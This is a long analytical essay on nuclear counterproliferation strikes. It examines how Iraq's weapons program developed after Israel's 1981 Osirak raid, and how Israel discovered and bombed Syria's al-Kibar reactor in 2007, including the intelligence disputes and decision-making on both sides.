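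EMIS suited a country that wanted to work alone and unnoticed. The main equipment was on no export control list, and Iraqi engineers with little experience could build the large, stationary parts for the prototypes themselves. If one machine broke down, the others could keep running. The drawbacks were high costs and a long development period before the machines would produce much. Iraq's second choice was gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through porous barriers. Iraq judged centrifuges, which must spin at very high speed, too difficult for the time being.

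Progress was poor for six years. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes meeting after meeting where scientists blamed each other for delays. In 1985 their leaders promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody would tell him. When they could no longer hide the delays, they blamed another agency, which was run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the weapons program.

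The diffusion group had moved to a new site north of Baghdad in 1987 and turned to centrifuges. Khidhir Hamza, who had worked on diffusion, said the group's leader, Mahdi Obeidi, had boasted to Kamel that he could separate uranium and then failed. Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere. German centrifuge experts advised Obeidi's group from 1988 to 1990, and Albright considers their help the key to its steady progress.

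Meanwhile, a Yugoslav firm had begun building the first EMIS production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Iraq started building an identical plant on its own at Sharqat, about 200 kilometers to the northwest. Each was meant to produce 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, or about 40 to 50 kilograms from uranium that was already slightly enriched. Iraq looked for slightly enriched uranium abroad but found none.

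Iraq formally decided to build nuclear weapons in 1988, when it expected to have its own enriched uranium within a few years, and set the summer of 1991 as the date for the first weapon. The design its scientists had in mind in 1988 was too heavy for any Iraqi missile. By early 1991 they had nearly finished a design about 120 centimeters across, but Iraq's main missile, the Al Hussein, could carry a warhead no more than 80 centimeters across.

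### The crash program of 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. About two weeks later, its leaders ordered scientists to build a bomb within six months from reactor fuel that Iraq already held under IAEA safeguards. Israel's 1981 strike had destroyed the reactor but not the fuel, so Iraq still had the roughly 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent that France had shipped in 1980. According to Reiter, Iraq planned to enrich another 14 kilograms from 80 to 93 percent in about 50 centrifuges and add it to the French uranium.

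The extra enrichment would have turned the 14 kilograms into about 12, assuming no losses. Iraq would then have had the equivalent of two fresh loads of Osirak fuel, which Donnelly estimated was enough for one bomb.

That fall Kamel told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of having nuclear weapons, which Braut-Hegghammer says was untrue. The crash effort was several months behind schedule when American and allied bombing stopped it in January 1991. The scientists had not yet built the centrifuges or solved several problems in the bomb's design. The IAEA concluded that this effort was separate from the long-term program, which would not have produced a bomb from Iraq's own uranium before late 1992.

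| Route | State of the work in August 1990 | Earliest likely result |
|---|---|---|
| EMIS at Tarmiya | At least a year behind schedule | First 15 kg in 1992, or in 1993 or later with natural uranium |
| Centrifuges | One working machine | A plant with 1,000 machines in 1993 or 1994 |
| Crash program | Just ordered | One crude device in the second half of 1991 |

The state of the centrifuge work and Jafar's estimate of when the plant would be ready come from Reiter, and the other dates come from Albright. All the dates depend on the equipment working, which was doubtful, especially for the EMIS machines.

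### How large the program became

Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. The figures are now a standard part of the argument that the raid backfired. For example, Scoblete's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) quotes a passage that repeats Reiter's figures with no discussion of where he got them.

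Reiter cites Jafar's memoir and a 2003 television interview with Hamza, whose former co-author came to think he exaggerated. Reiter does not say whether the sums are yearly budgets or totals, or what year the higher figures describe. In a note he puts the growth at "some 15-fold," but his numbers imply about 17-fold for staff and 25-fold for money.

The staff figure has some independent support. In 1993 the CIA told Congress that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, though Albright thought that only a few hundred people were essential. The $10 billion figure is harder to believe. Albright estimated that all five enrichment methods Iraq tried cost "more than $1 billion." That is a lower limit and leaves out work on the bomb itself, but a total of $10 billion would still be surprising. Iraq clearly expanded the program a great deal, but the $10 billion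 figure is too doubtful to use as evidence of how much.

### What outsiders could see

A strike can change how soon the target state could have a weapon, how hard that state tries to get one, and how much outsiders can see of its efforts. People often conflate these effects when they argue about whether the raid worked. The effect on visibility is the easiest to establish, because the CIA recorded what it believed at the time and inspectors later learned what Iraq had been doing.

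By June 1983 Jafar's office had been working on enrichment for about a year and a half. That month the CIA wrote in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* that it still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq." The agency had noticed that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy, and it listed some suspicious purchases and inquiries, including an interest in powerful Japanese computers and in turning uranium into metal. But it thought Iraq's only real chance of getting material for a bomb by the early 1990s was a reactor, and that Iraq would struggle to hide one for long.

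Censors cut many passages from the assessment before its release. The only enrichment method discussed in the released text is laser separation, which the analysts did not expect to work in the foreseeable future. They predicted that without much more foreign help, Iraq could not produce material for a bomb before the 1990s. They were right about the date, but a government relying on the assessment would have watched for a reactor purchase while Iraq was building magnets to enrich uranium.

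The IAEA also failed to detect the program, although Iraq remained under its safeguards throughout. An IAEA article from 1992 describes years of press speculation about secret Iraqi activities, but "no hard information." Tarmiya and Sharqat had no foreign monitors like those at Osirak.

Inspectors with much wider powers arrived in May 1991, after Iraq's defeat. One of their first aims was to trace a suspected centrifuge program, but Iraq's work on electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) was further advanced. Iraq tried to conceal the whole program by removing the EMIS equipment from Tuwaitha and Tarmiya and hiding it, according to an IAEA report that FAS reproduces. Iraq gave a fuller account in July 1991 but still left out much of its work on centrifuges and on the bomb itself.

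The crash program stayed secret until August 1995, when Kamel defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents, 17 tonnes of high-strength steel and enough carbon fiber for more than 1,000 centrifuges. Three months later, inspectors located a Swiss machine for making centrifuge rotors that had been in Jordan since 1991. The National Monitoring Directorate's *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), an Iraqi government document, counts 5,057 person-days of inspection between May 1991 and July 1997. That is roughly 800 a year, about eight times the maximum that the IAEA's agreement with Iraq had allowed at the two French reactors.

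Concealment also protected the program from bombs. In 1991 the United States and its allies attacked Iraq's nuclear sites for weeks, with far more aircraft than Israel had used. They missed significant parts of the enrichment program because they did not know those parts existed, and inspectors destroyed what was left. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, warns that a strike can drive a program underground and give the rest of the world a false sense of security.

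The raid was only partly responsible for the loss of visibility. Reiter concedes that strict inspections at Osirak might eventually have led Iraq to build secret plants even without the raid, but he thinks the raid made it do so sooner.

### Did the raid delay a bomb?

Many politicians have credited the raid with a long delay to Iraq's nuclear program. The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at up to 15 years. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the 1991 war, personally thanked the pilots for making his job easier. Bill Clinton later said that the raid "kept Saddam from developing nuclear power." Fields quotes and disputes Clinton's remark in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*.

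Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's 2004 article the best case for this view. Tamsett argued that the loss of Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, where it ran into supply, scientific and engineering problems it could not solve. Without the raid, Iraq might have spent the same resources on secret plutonium reactors. He took Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 as proof that the raid had worked.

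Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 does not by itself settle the matter, since Iraq might also have had none if Israel had left the reactor standing. Tamsett's argument holds only if Osirak, or a secret reactor modeled on it, would have given Iraq enough plutonium for a bomb before then. He assumed that Osirak could make 25 kilograms a year, even more than Richter, the former inspector, had told the Senate.

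The estimated effect of the raid depends heavily on that assumption. If the reactor had started up in July 1981 and nobody had interfered, Iraq would have had the 5 kilograms needed for a sophisticated bomb by early 1982 at the Israeli rate of 8 kilograms a year. This is more than ten years before the IAEA's earliest date for a bomb made with Iraq's own enriched uranium. At the CIA's lower rate of 1 kilogram a year, Iraq would have had 5 kilograms in mid-1986 and the 15 kilograms for a cruder bomb only in mid-1996, by which time the enrichment plants might already have supplied enough uranium. Depending on the figures used, the raid therefore delayed an Iraqi bomb by anywhere from no time to about a decade.

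Reiter answers that the French or the inspectors would have interfered. He adds that by 1991 Iraq had still not solved many bomb design problems, including the explosive lenses that squeeze the core and the device that starts the chain reaction. A plutonium bomb would also have needed both. He concludes that the raid caused no substantial delay and that Iraq would probably have had no weapon by 1991 even without it. Betts, in *The Osirak fallacy*, also found no evidence of delay and thought the raid might have sped up the program.

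Reiter's point about bomb design is his strongest, because it does not depend on anyone's vigilance. Its weakness is that Iraq's scientists might have started on the design earlier if they had been collecting plutonium in the early 1980s. Iraq decided to build weapons only in 1988, when it expected to have enriched uranium soon. Hamza has claimed that without the raid Iraq would have had a weapon by 1990. Reiter replies that this would have required faster breakthroughs from a much smaller staff.

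A better argument for some delay does not depend on secret plutonium production at Osirak. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief reports recent evidence that Iraq wanted Osirak mainly to learn how to run a larger reactor, outside safeguards, that was better suited to making plutonium. By destroying Osirak, Israel took away that chance to learn. Project 182 then failed to get past the design stage, and the scientists had to begin again with a technology that few of them knew. In her 2011 article, Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the attack forced Iraq onto a "more difficult" and slower technical route.

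Tamsett also argued that the raid drew attention to Iraq and made foreign suppliers more careful. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) calls this stigma an indirect benefit and points to France's refusal to help after 1981. But the CIA explained the suppliers' caution differently. Soon after the raid, Saddam publicly asked other countries to help the Arabs get nuclear weapons to deter Israel. The agency called this clumsy and thought it had made Iraq's Western partners more aware of the risk. The caution did not last. By 1990 Iraq had obtained centrifuge technology and an X-ray machine for weapons tests from Germany, a high-speed camera from Japan and an EMIS plant from Yugoslavia.

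### Did Saddam want a bomb more after the raid?

Several Iraqi scientists say that the raid turned a vague interest into a real program. Jafar told inspectors that the raid was a good catalyst for enrichment and that Iraq could not have carried out the program without it. According to Arms Control Wonk (2005), a nuclear policy blog, the scientists cited in Reiter's footnotes were unanimous that the secret weapons effort dated from the days after the attack. Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Jafar and others after 2003, described the program before the raid as "directionless and disorganized."

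These witnesses were not neutral. When Jafar spoke to the inspectors, Iraq was still denying that it had ever meant to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak, and blaming the raid for everything that followed supported that denial. But Saddam's treatment of Jafar, his best physicist, supports their account. Saddam kept him in prison before the raid, then released him afterward and gave him an office, a budget and an order to work on nuclear weapons. The imprisonment is hard to explain if an urgent weapons program was already under way.

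Records that American forces captured in Iraq after 2003 show what Saddam was saying at the time. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) quotes a speech he gave at a military university in June 1978. He said that if the Arabs attacked Israel, Israel would threaten to use its atomic bomb and they would have to stop. If they had a bomb too, each side would deter the other, and the Arabs could fight on with conventional armies. In March 1979 he told senior officials that this would allow a long war of attrition to win back the land Israel had taken in 1967. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) concludes that his attraction to nuclear weapons "revolved around offensive objectives."

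Saddam already wanted a bomb before the raid. In a March 1979 meeting he talked about getting one from the Soviet Union, saying "we only want one weapon," but he did not describe a plan to make it at Osirak. The records fit Braut-Hegghammer's account of a leader who strongly wanted a bomb but had no organized program. The raid gave him a further reason to want one, since Israel had shown that it could hit Iraq at will.

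Israel had a better case for fearing Saddam's intentions than its intelligence services could have proved in 1981, but a weaker case for fearing the Osirak reactor. If Saddam meant to start a war under the protection of a bomb, even a delay of two or three years was valuable. The institute's essay states that the raid set the program back "by several years," but gives no evidence for the length of the delay.

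In 1991 Saddam did something very similar to his war plan, though he was a poor strategist and the plan itself might never have gone beyond talk. Iraq had no nuclear weapon, but he reasoned that its many chemical weapons would keep Israel from answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. He then fired about 40 conventional missiles at Israel. Some were aimed at the nuclear center at Dimona, an attack Iraq described as revenge for Osirak.

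### With Osirak intact and Kuwait invaded

Judging the raid requires guessing what would have happened without it. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait makes this harder, because the war that followed ended the weapons program whether or not the raid had made it worse. A useful scenario to consider is therefore one in which Israel left Osirak alone and Iraq still invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

If Israel had not struck Osirak, the United States would have faced a nuclear-armed Iraq, on Tamsett's reading. On Reiter's reading, Iraq would have had a reactor under inspection, little or no plutonium and no finished bomb design, and the 1991 war would have gone much as it did. Braut-Hegghammer's account suggests that Iraq's nuclear program might have continued to drift as it had in the 1970s, perhaps leaving the coalition without a large hidden program to find.

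None of them says much about what Iraq would have done with a working Osirak once it had invaded Kuwait and stopped caring about the treaty. The French technicians' right of access would have expired in 1989. Iraq could have expelled the inspectors and run the reactor purely to make plutonium, just as it did try to use its safeguarded fuel for a bomb. At the Israeli rate, the reactor would have made a little over 3 kilograms of plutonium in the roughly five months between the invasion and the bombing, less than the smallest amount needed for a bomb. Iraq would also have had to reprocess the fuel during an international embargo, with no new fuel coming in.

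The larger danger would have been the fuel. A working reactor would have needed regular deliveries, and if France had kept sending uranium enriched to 93 percent, Iraq might have had more than one load by August 1990. The crash program would then have had less need for centrifuges, which Iraq had not built. But Reiter thinks France might have switched to low-enriched Caramel fuel even without the raid, which would have removed most of this danger too.

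The comparison would be different if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait. Braut-Hegghammer thinks that Iraq would then most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s, and the Arms Control Association and Fields judge it at least possible. Reiter quotes Albright's projection that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995, and by 1997 would have been making enough for three more each year. Without the raid, Iraq might have started this program years later or not at all. If so, the raid delayed the danger by a few years in the early 1980s but led to a greater one in the 1990s, which Israel escaped because Saddam invaded Kuwait, a mistake Israel could not have foreseen.

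Of the three readings, Braut-Hegghammer's fits the evidence best. It explains both why the scientists all date the program from the raid and why the program took so long. However, the captured records and the early studies of enrichment make it likely that Saddam would have ordered a secret program eventually even without the raid, so the raid probably brought the decision forward.

### Evidence from other attacks

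In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, from the Allied operations against Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War to the bombing of al-Kibar. They found that peacetime attacks had delayed the target country's program, but only modestly. Wartime attacks achieved less, because the attackers often missed the target or did not know where the important sites were.

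The finding that peacetime strikes caused a modest delay rests on two cases. In their 2012 article, the same two researchers count Israel's raids on Osirak in Iraq and al-Kibar in Syria as the only peacetime strikes since 1941, so the other 14 attacks in their sample must have taken place during wars. Anyone who accepts Reiter's account of Osirak will dispute the finding for that strike.

In their statistical work, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied when states attack nuclear facilities, not what the attacks achieve. They collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state had struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states do so when they feel highly threatened, especially by a country they have already fought. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an earlier version of the study, adds that the prospect of retaliation or international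 condemnation does not seem to deter attackers.

This result shows why simple comparisons can mislead. Attackers choose the programs they fear most, and the governments behind those programs may already be the most determined. A state that tries harder after a strike might have done so anyway, and one that gives up may have done so because of a later war or a change of government. Two peacetime cases are far too few to separate these influences.

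Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests that the outcome of a strike depends on how far the program has advanced. A state that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while one that can already make its own nuclear fuel may rush to build a bomb. She expects mixed results for states in between. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, but Iraq doesn't fit it neatly. Its program in 1981 was small and depended on foreign suppliers, which should have made giving up attractive, but Saddam had oil money to rebuild and could release an imprisoned physicist to work on the program.

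In Kreps and Fuhrmann's cases, the attacks that delayed a program came well before the threat was imminent. This also fits Yadlin's dilemma between striking early and striking legitimately.

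## Al-Kibar, 2007: a secret reactor and an unclaimed strike

The Israelis had known where Iraq's reactor was and argued about its purpose, but for years they did not know that Syria had one. Construction at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert near the Euphrates, probably began in 2001. Israel got proof of the reactor only in March 2007, six months before bombing it.

### From North Korean visitors to a scientist's computer

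American intelligence agencies had been collecting hints since construction began. Officials described them to reporters on April 24, 2008, in a session published as *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). In 2001 the agencies learned of dealings between North Korean nuclear organizations and high-level Syrian officials. After reviewing older reports, they concluded that the dealings had probably begun as early as 1997. By 2003 they thought the two countries were probably cooperating on something nuclear, judging by which North Koreans were involved, but they did not know what or where. In 2005 they picked up signs of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region. Analysts then searched satellite images and found a large building they could not explain.

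Other accounts date some of this earlier. Michael Hayden, the CIA director at the time of the strike, says in Ynet's *Ex-CIA director* that the American imagery agency had marked the site as "enigmatic" in 2004. Oleson (2019), in *The Destruction of Al-Kibar*, adds that the National Security Agency noticed an unusual number of phone calls between North Korea and al-Kibar in spring 2004. The NSA sent its file to Unit 8200, the Israeli signals unit that had followed the Osirak project.

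The satellite images did little to show what the building was. In the only good ones, it was already finished on the outside, with no visible cooling system, large ventilation ducts or heavy power supply. Hayden said it looked like a Walmart from the air. The Syrians had added thin outer walls and a false roof to hide its shape, which resembled that of the plutonium reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea. They had also built it in a canyon that hid it from view, and had left the site without air defenses, which might have drawn attention.

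The Syrians were just as careful with their messages. General Muhammad Suleiman, an aide to President Bashar al-Assad, ran the project outside the regular army. Ynet reports that he sent anything important by motorcycle courier, in envelopes sealed with wax, and that even the army's chief of staff did not know about the reactor. Unit 8200 had far less to intercept than at Osirak, where foreign contractors had communicated by telex and telephone for years.

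By 2006 Israeli military intelligence had a team looking for nuclear programs in neighboring countries, and the team suspected a reactor near the Euphrates. Amos Yadlin, who headed military intelligence at the time, says in *Ending Secrecy, Israel Says It Bombed Syrian Reactor in 2007* (2018) that the evidence was like a 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzle, of which Israel had about 50 pieces in 2006.

The Mossad supplied most of the rest. According to *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), its agents broke into the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, in early March 2007 while he was out, and left within an hour with the contents of his computer. *Der Spiegel* placed the operation in London. The files included about three dozen color photographs taken inside the building, some of which showed North Korean workers. Yadlin estimated that this brought Israel to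 500 pieces. On March 8, Mossad director Meir Dagan showed the material to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert.

The Israelis told the Americans in April. Defense Minister Amir Peretz, whose English was poor, used an index card to break the news to his American counterpart, Robert Gates. Dagan took the photographs to Washington and showed them to Hayden, Vice President Dick Cheney and Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser. Israel knew little about North Korea's part in the deal, and Dagan wanted the CIA to check the pictures against what the agency knew.

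President George W. Bush, who had gone to war in Iraq four years earlier over weapons that did not exist, told his intelligence chiefs to be sure and to keep the matter secret. Hayden's experts first checked whether the photographs were fakes, and had doubts about only one, where the lettering on a truck looked altered. They then matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite images of the building. The interior photographs showed a steel-lined concrete vessel and vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, arranged in a pattern like the one at Yongbyon. A separate team with no prior knowledge of the affair tried to argue that the building was something else, but concluded that it was either a nuclear reactor or a fake one.

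Hayden later argued that the CIA would soon have worked this out without Israel's help. In a speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), he said that pipes for a massive cooling system, laid to the river in the spring of 2007, would have left little doubt. Jeffrey Lewis, who runs the blog, is suspicious of the account because it flatters the agency so much. Even if Hayden was right, a government that waited for the pipes would have had only months to decide what to do, because the pipeline and pump house looked finished by early August.

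### Who was slow

Israel spent heavily on watching Syria but missed the reactor for about five years. Harel and Benn report in *No Longer a Secret* that several senior intelligence figures consider this the worst Israeli intelligence failure since the surprise attack that began the Yom Kippur War in 1973.

Yadlin rejects the charge in INSS's *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria*, written with a colleague. It calls the discovery a strategic surprise but not a failure, because Israel found the reactor before it was running and long before Syria could have had a bomb. It adds that Iran's program had taken priority. Yadlin was defending his own record, and finding the reactor before it ran is a lenient test. WGBH's *Israel Acknowledges Having Bombed a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor in 2007* (2018) quotes the Israeli military as saying it had expected the reactor to become active toward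 the end of 2007. Israel therefore got its proof about nine months before then. It got that proof because one official had kept photographs of the secret reactor on a computer he took abroad.

The agencies also dispute which of them was slower. Yadlin says he had to persuade a skeptical Mossad that Syria had a nuclear program, and former Mossad leaders do not deny it in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's intelligence battle over 2007 Syrian nuclear operation*. Tamir Pardo, a later director, explained that the Mossad had penetrated Syria so thoroughly that missing such a project seemed inconceivable, so many in the agency thought the tip was false. The Mossad investigated anyway, and ran several inconclusive operations before the one that produced the photographs. Oleson's account is more favorable to the Mossad's analysts. He says they reported a Syrian program as early as February 2004, but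 Dagan doubted them.

The accounts agree that the Mossad's leaders were skeptical. Pardo's explanation is that the Mossad had good access to the rest of the Syrian state, so its officers treated the lack of reports about a reactor as evidence that there was none. Suleiman had designed his organization to produce that result.

### Four judgments and a "low confidence" label

The American agencies gave Bush four conclusions and told him how well the evidence supported each.

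| Conclusion | Confidence at the time of the strike | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Interior photographs that matched the satellite images |
| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade | High | Repeated visits, purchases of equipment |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium, higher afterward | Likeness to Yongbyon, a cargo transfer in 2006, North Korean officials in the area |
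| The reactor was for a weapons program | Low | No other plausible use, but no sign of the other parts of a program |

The officials who briefed reporters in 2008 said they believed the reactor was for weapons. They insisted that "low confidence" described how much of that conclusion was evidence and how much was inference, and did not mean they thought it was probably wrong. The reactor had no power lines or switching equipment, so it could not supply electricity, and it was less suitable for research than facilities Syria already had. They saw no use for it except to make plutonium, and no reason for Syria to accept the expense and political risk except to build a bomb.

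Much of it was inference because the analysts could not find the rest of a weapons program. A gas-cooled graphite reactor of this kind runs on natural uranium, so Syria did not need enrichment, but it did need a plant to make fuel rods, a reprocessing plant and a group working on the bomb. One official agreed with a reporter that the reactor made no sense without reprocessing. When asked where the uranium would come from, the officials had nothing they could share. Crail's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* notes that Syria's known work on extracting uranium had never gone beyond laboratory scale.

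The label may also have had a political purpose. Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011) quotes the journalist Bob Woodward, who reported that Hayden shaped his presentation to discourage a strike because he thought the intelligence was weak. The CIA team later had a commemorative coin made with the words "No core/No war." According to Lewis, the team wanted to prevent the reactor from operating, but without starting a war. The administration was less guarded in public. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued on the day of the briefing, said there was good reason to believe the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, and that Syria's cover-up had reinforced this view. The statement left out the low-confidence label, although the intelligence officials said that same day that the label had not changed.

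Lewis saw no reason to be reassured by the missing plants, since Syria had hidden a reactor and could also have hidden a smaller plant. Inspectors have since shown that he was at least partly right. After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government gave them access, and in September 2026 the IAEA reported that the old government had made fuel for the reactor inside Syria. It also linked another location to "planned reprocessing activities," according to Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The CIA had therefore missed a fuel plant, but as far as anyone knows, the reprocessing plant had only been planned.

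Whether Syria meant the reactor for weapons is still an open question. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the reactor was very efficient at making material for weapons but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, sees no evidence of a Syrian weapons program and thinks the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea, perhaps for resale (Zappei, 2026, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*). The American agencies considered that possibility in 2007 and rejected it, concluding that North Korea's motive was money. The planned reprocessing site suggests that someone intended to separate the plutonium in Syria, but it doesn't show who would have received it.

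### Why Bush refused and Olmert did not

Bush and his advisers debated the evidence at the White House residence on June 17, off his public schedule. Only Cheney argued for an American strike. Hayden set out the four conclusions, and by Hayden's account Bush replied that this was "not imminent danger, and therefore, we will not do this." Two days later Olmert asked Bush in person to bomb the reactor, and said that Israel would do it if the United States did not. On July 13 Bush told Olmert by telephone that he preferred diplomacy. In his memoir, which Ynet excerpted, Bush recalls saying that he could not justify attacking a sovereign nation unless his agencies "stand up and say it's a weapons program."

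Bush asked whether the danger was imminent, which applied the test for a preemptive strike to a preventive one, and no unfinished reactor could have met that test. The Begin Doctrine does not require imminence. Olmert believed Israel could not wait for more evidence, because the reactor would be running by the time anyone found a reprocessing plant.

According to the INSS paper, the two governments shared all their information and disagreed only about what it meant for them. The Americans focused on when Syria could have a bomb, which was years away because Syria still needed separated plutonium, a warhead and a missile to carry it. The Israelis focused on when the reactor would start up, because they expected to lose the option of bombing it then, and that was only months away. The two estimates could both be correct, but they led to opposite policies.

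Bush's alternative was an ultimatum. He would publish the photographs, demand that Syria dismantle the reactor under the supervision of the five permanent members of the Security Council, and threaten an attack if it refused. Olmert thought Assad would stall until the reactor was running. Israel would also lose the element of surprise, and Assad could move air defenses to the site or, as one American official put it, build a kindergarten next to it. Hayden thought Syria would also have time to take some of the 7,000 Americans in the country hostage. Bush also needed Israel's permission to use its photographs, and Dagan refused to give it.

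Washington had other reasons to hold back. American forces were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Gates half-joked that every administration "gets one preëmptive war against a Muslim country" and that this one had used its turn. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice was pursuing nuclear talks with North Korea and a Middle East peace conference. She had also lost faith in the Israeli military after its poor performance against Hezbollah in Lebanon in 2006, and feared a wider war. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) attributes the American reluctance mainly to the Iraq war, which had left American intelligence agencies unwilling to support another big military operation that depended on their judgment.

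The low-confidence label probably made it easier for Bush to refuse. If the United States attacked, it would have to explain itself to Congress and the world and disclose that the intelligence came from Israel. Israel planned to say nothing, so its evidence only had to convince its own security cabinet. Choosing diplomacy was also less risky for Bush than it might seem. Hayden recalls feeling fairly comfortable that Israel would strike the reactor if the United States did not. Bush never told Olmert not to strike, and promised that the Americans would keep the secret. An Israeli general said that Olmert did not ask for approval and took the lack of an objection as approval.

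### Why early September

Israel expected the reactor to start up toward the end of 2007, but American analysts thought it could start sooner. By early August they saw nothing left to build on the outside, so they had to assume that Syria could start the reactor at any time, though they thought it would probably need weeks or months of testing first. They couldn't estimate the date much more precisely because nobody had found the fuel. The reactor contained no fuel when Israel bombed it. The fuel was elsewhere in Syria, although the IAEA's published findings do not say when Syria made it.

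The Israelis worried about start-up because the site was only about 900 yards from the Euphrates. If they bombed a running reactor, radioactive material could get into the river, which flows into Iraq. Ehud Barak, who replaced Peretz as defense minister in June, told the security cabinet that a careful attack soon after start-up would not contaminate the river. His argument had some merit, because fission products would have had little time to build up. Olmert answered him at length, and most ministers sided with Olmert.

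Barak wanted more time. He told colleagues that he feared a repeat of the 2006 war and that the army in the north needed to prepare for Syrian retaliation. Globes' *Israel provides first-ever confirmation of Syrian nuclear reactor attack* (2018) also reports him saying that he delayed the operation so the air force could mount the best possible attack. Olmert suspected that Barak was waiting for an official inquiry into the 2006 war, due to report around the end of the year, which might force Olmert out and let Barak lead the strike himself. Barak complained to the journalist Yaakov Katz that Olmert was set on attacking and took little interest in the details. Hudson Institute's *Red Light Green Light*, a review of Katz's book, observes that the deadline worked in Olmert's favor, since almost everyone agreed that Israel had to destroy the reactor before it was operating.

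As in 1981, the start-up date strengthened the prime minister's case for a strike, because anyone who asked for time to prepare or try diplomacy could seem to be accepting a working reactor.

By late summer Olmert had another reason to hurry, because he feared that an American opposed to the raid would leak it and give Assad time to defend the site. Every minister and official he briefed had signed a secrecy pledge, but the number of people who knew was growing in both Israel and the United States. Oleson thinks this is why Israel acted so quickly once it was ready. On September 5 the security cabinet voted to strike, with one abstention, and left the timing to Olmert, Barak and Foreign Minister Tzipi Livni. The chief of staff recommended striking that night, and the three agreed.

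Eight aircraft flew up the coast and along the Turkish border, jammed Syria's air defenses and dropped 17 tons of explosives on the reactor shortly before 1 a.m. The strike killed at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen.

### Giving Assad room to deny it

Syria could do Israel much more harm in 2007 than Iraq could in 1981. It shared a border with Israel and had missiles with chemical warheads that could reach the whole country. Iraq had no such missiles and was already at war with Iran. The Israelis therefore planned the attack around how Assad would respond.

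Psychologists who had studied Assad for the army thought he might not retaliate if nobody forced him to admit the strike had happened. He had built the reactor in breach of his treaty obligations and failed to defend it, and he would not want Syrians or foreign governments to know either fact. Israeli officials called his ability to deny the strike his "zone of denial." To preserve it, they chose a small air raid over a broader one and decided not to claim responsibility.

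Dagan and the CIA disagreed about whether Assad would respond to a strike by going to war. Hayden's analysts expected war because they thought Assad was too weak to absorb another humiliation after foreign pressure had forced his troops out of Lebanon in 2005. Dagan argued that Assad had always avoided fighting Israel directly. He also thought Assad would not want even his Russian allies to learn about the reactor. Hayden later conceded that "Meir was right" and his own analysts were wrong.

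Syria first said that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace, met air defense fire and dropped munitions in a deserted area. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that the aircraft had hit an unused military building, while his ambassador to the United Nations still insisted that nothing had been bombed. Syria put its mobile missiles on high alert but did not fire them.

Israel worked to keep other governments quiet too. It briefed Egypt and Jordan and asked their leaders not to comment, and Olmert flew to Moscow to inform the Russians. Oleson reports that Olmert also asked Turkey's prime minister to tell Assad that Israel would not tolerate another nuclear plant but planned no further attack. In Washington, Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's role, but Rice wanted to protect the talks with Pyongyang, and the administration said nothing publicly. That fall it told 22 members of Congress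 and nobody else outside the government.

Syria itself announced the intrusion, and journalists soon reported that Israel had bombed something nuclear, but Assad could still deny the story because no government had confirmed it. American officials ended the official silence on April 24, 2008, a little over seven months after the strike. They had decided that the risk of retaliation had faded, and they hoped that disclosure would push North Korea to account for its nuclear exports. The Washington Times' *Nuclear disclosure* (2008) also cites pressure from Congress, where members of the intelligence committees were angry that they had not been told. Israel did not confirm the raid until March 21, 2018, by which time civil war had left Syria far less able to respond. The War Zone's *Israel Details Long Secret Raid On Syrian Nuclear Reactor* suggests that the debate over Iran and rivalries among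 Israeli politicians also influenced the timing.

It is hard to say how much the silence achieved. Assad did not retaliate, as the Israelis had predicted, and apparently for the reasons they gave. But he had also stayed out of the 2006 war, when there was no raid for him to deny, so he might have held back in 2007 even if Israel had claimed the strike. He did not retaliate after the American disclosure either, although by then the time for retaliating had passed.

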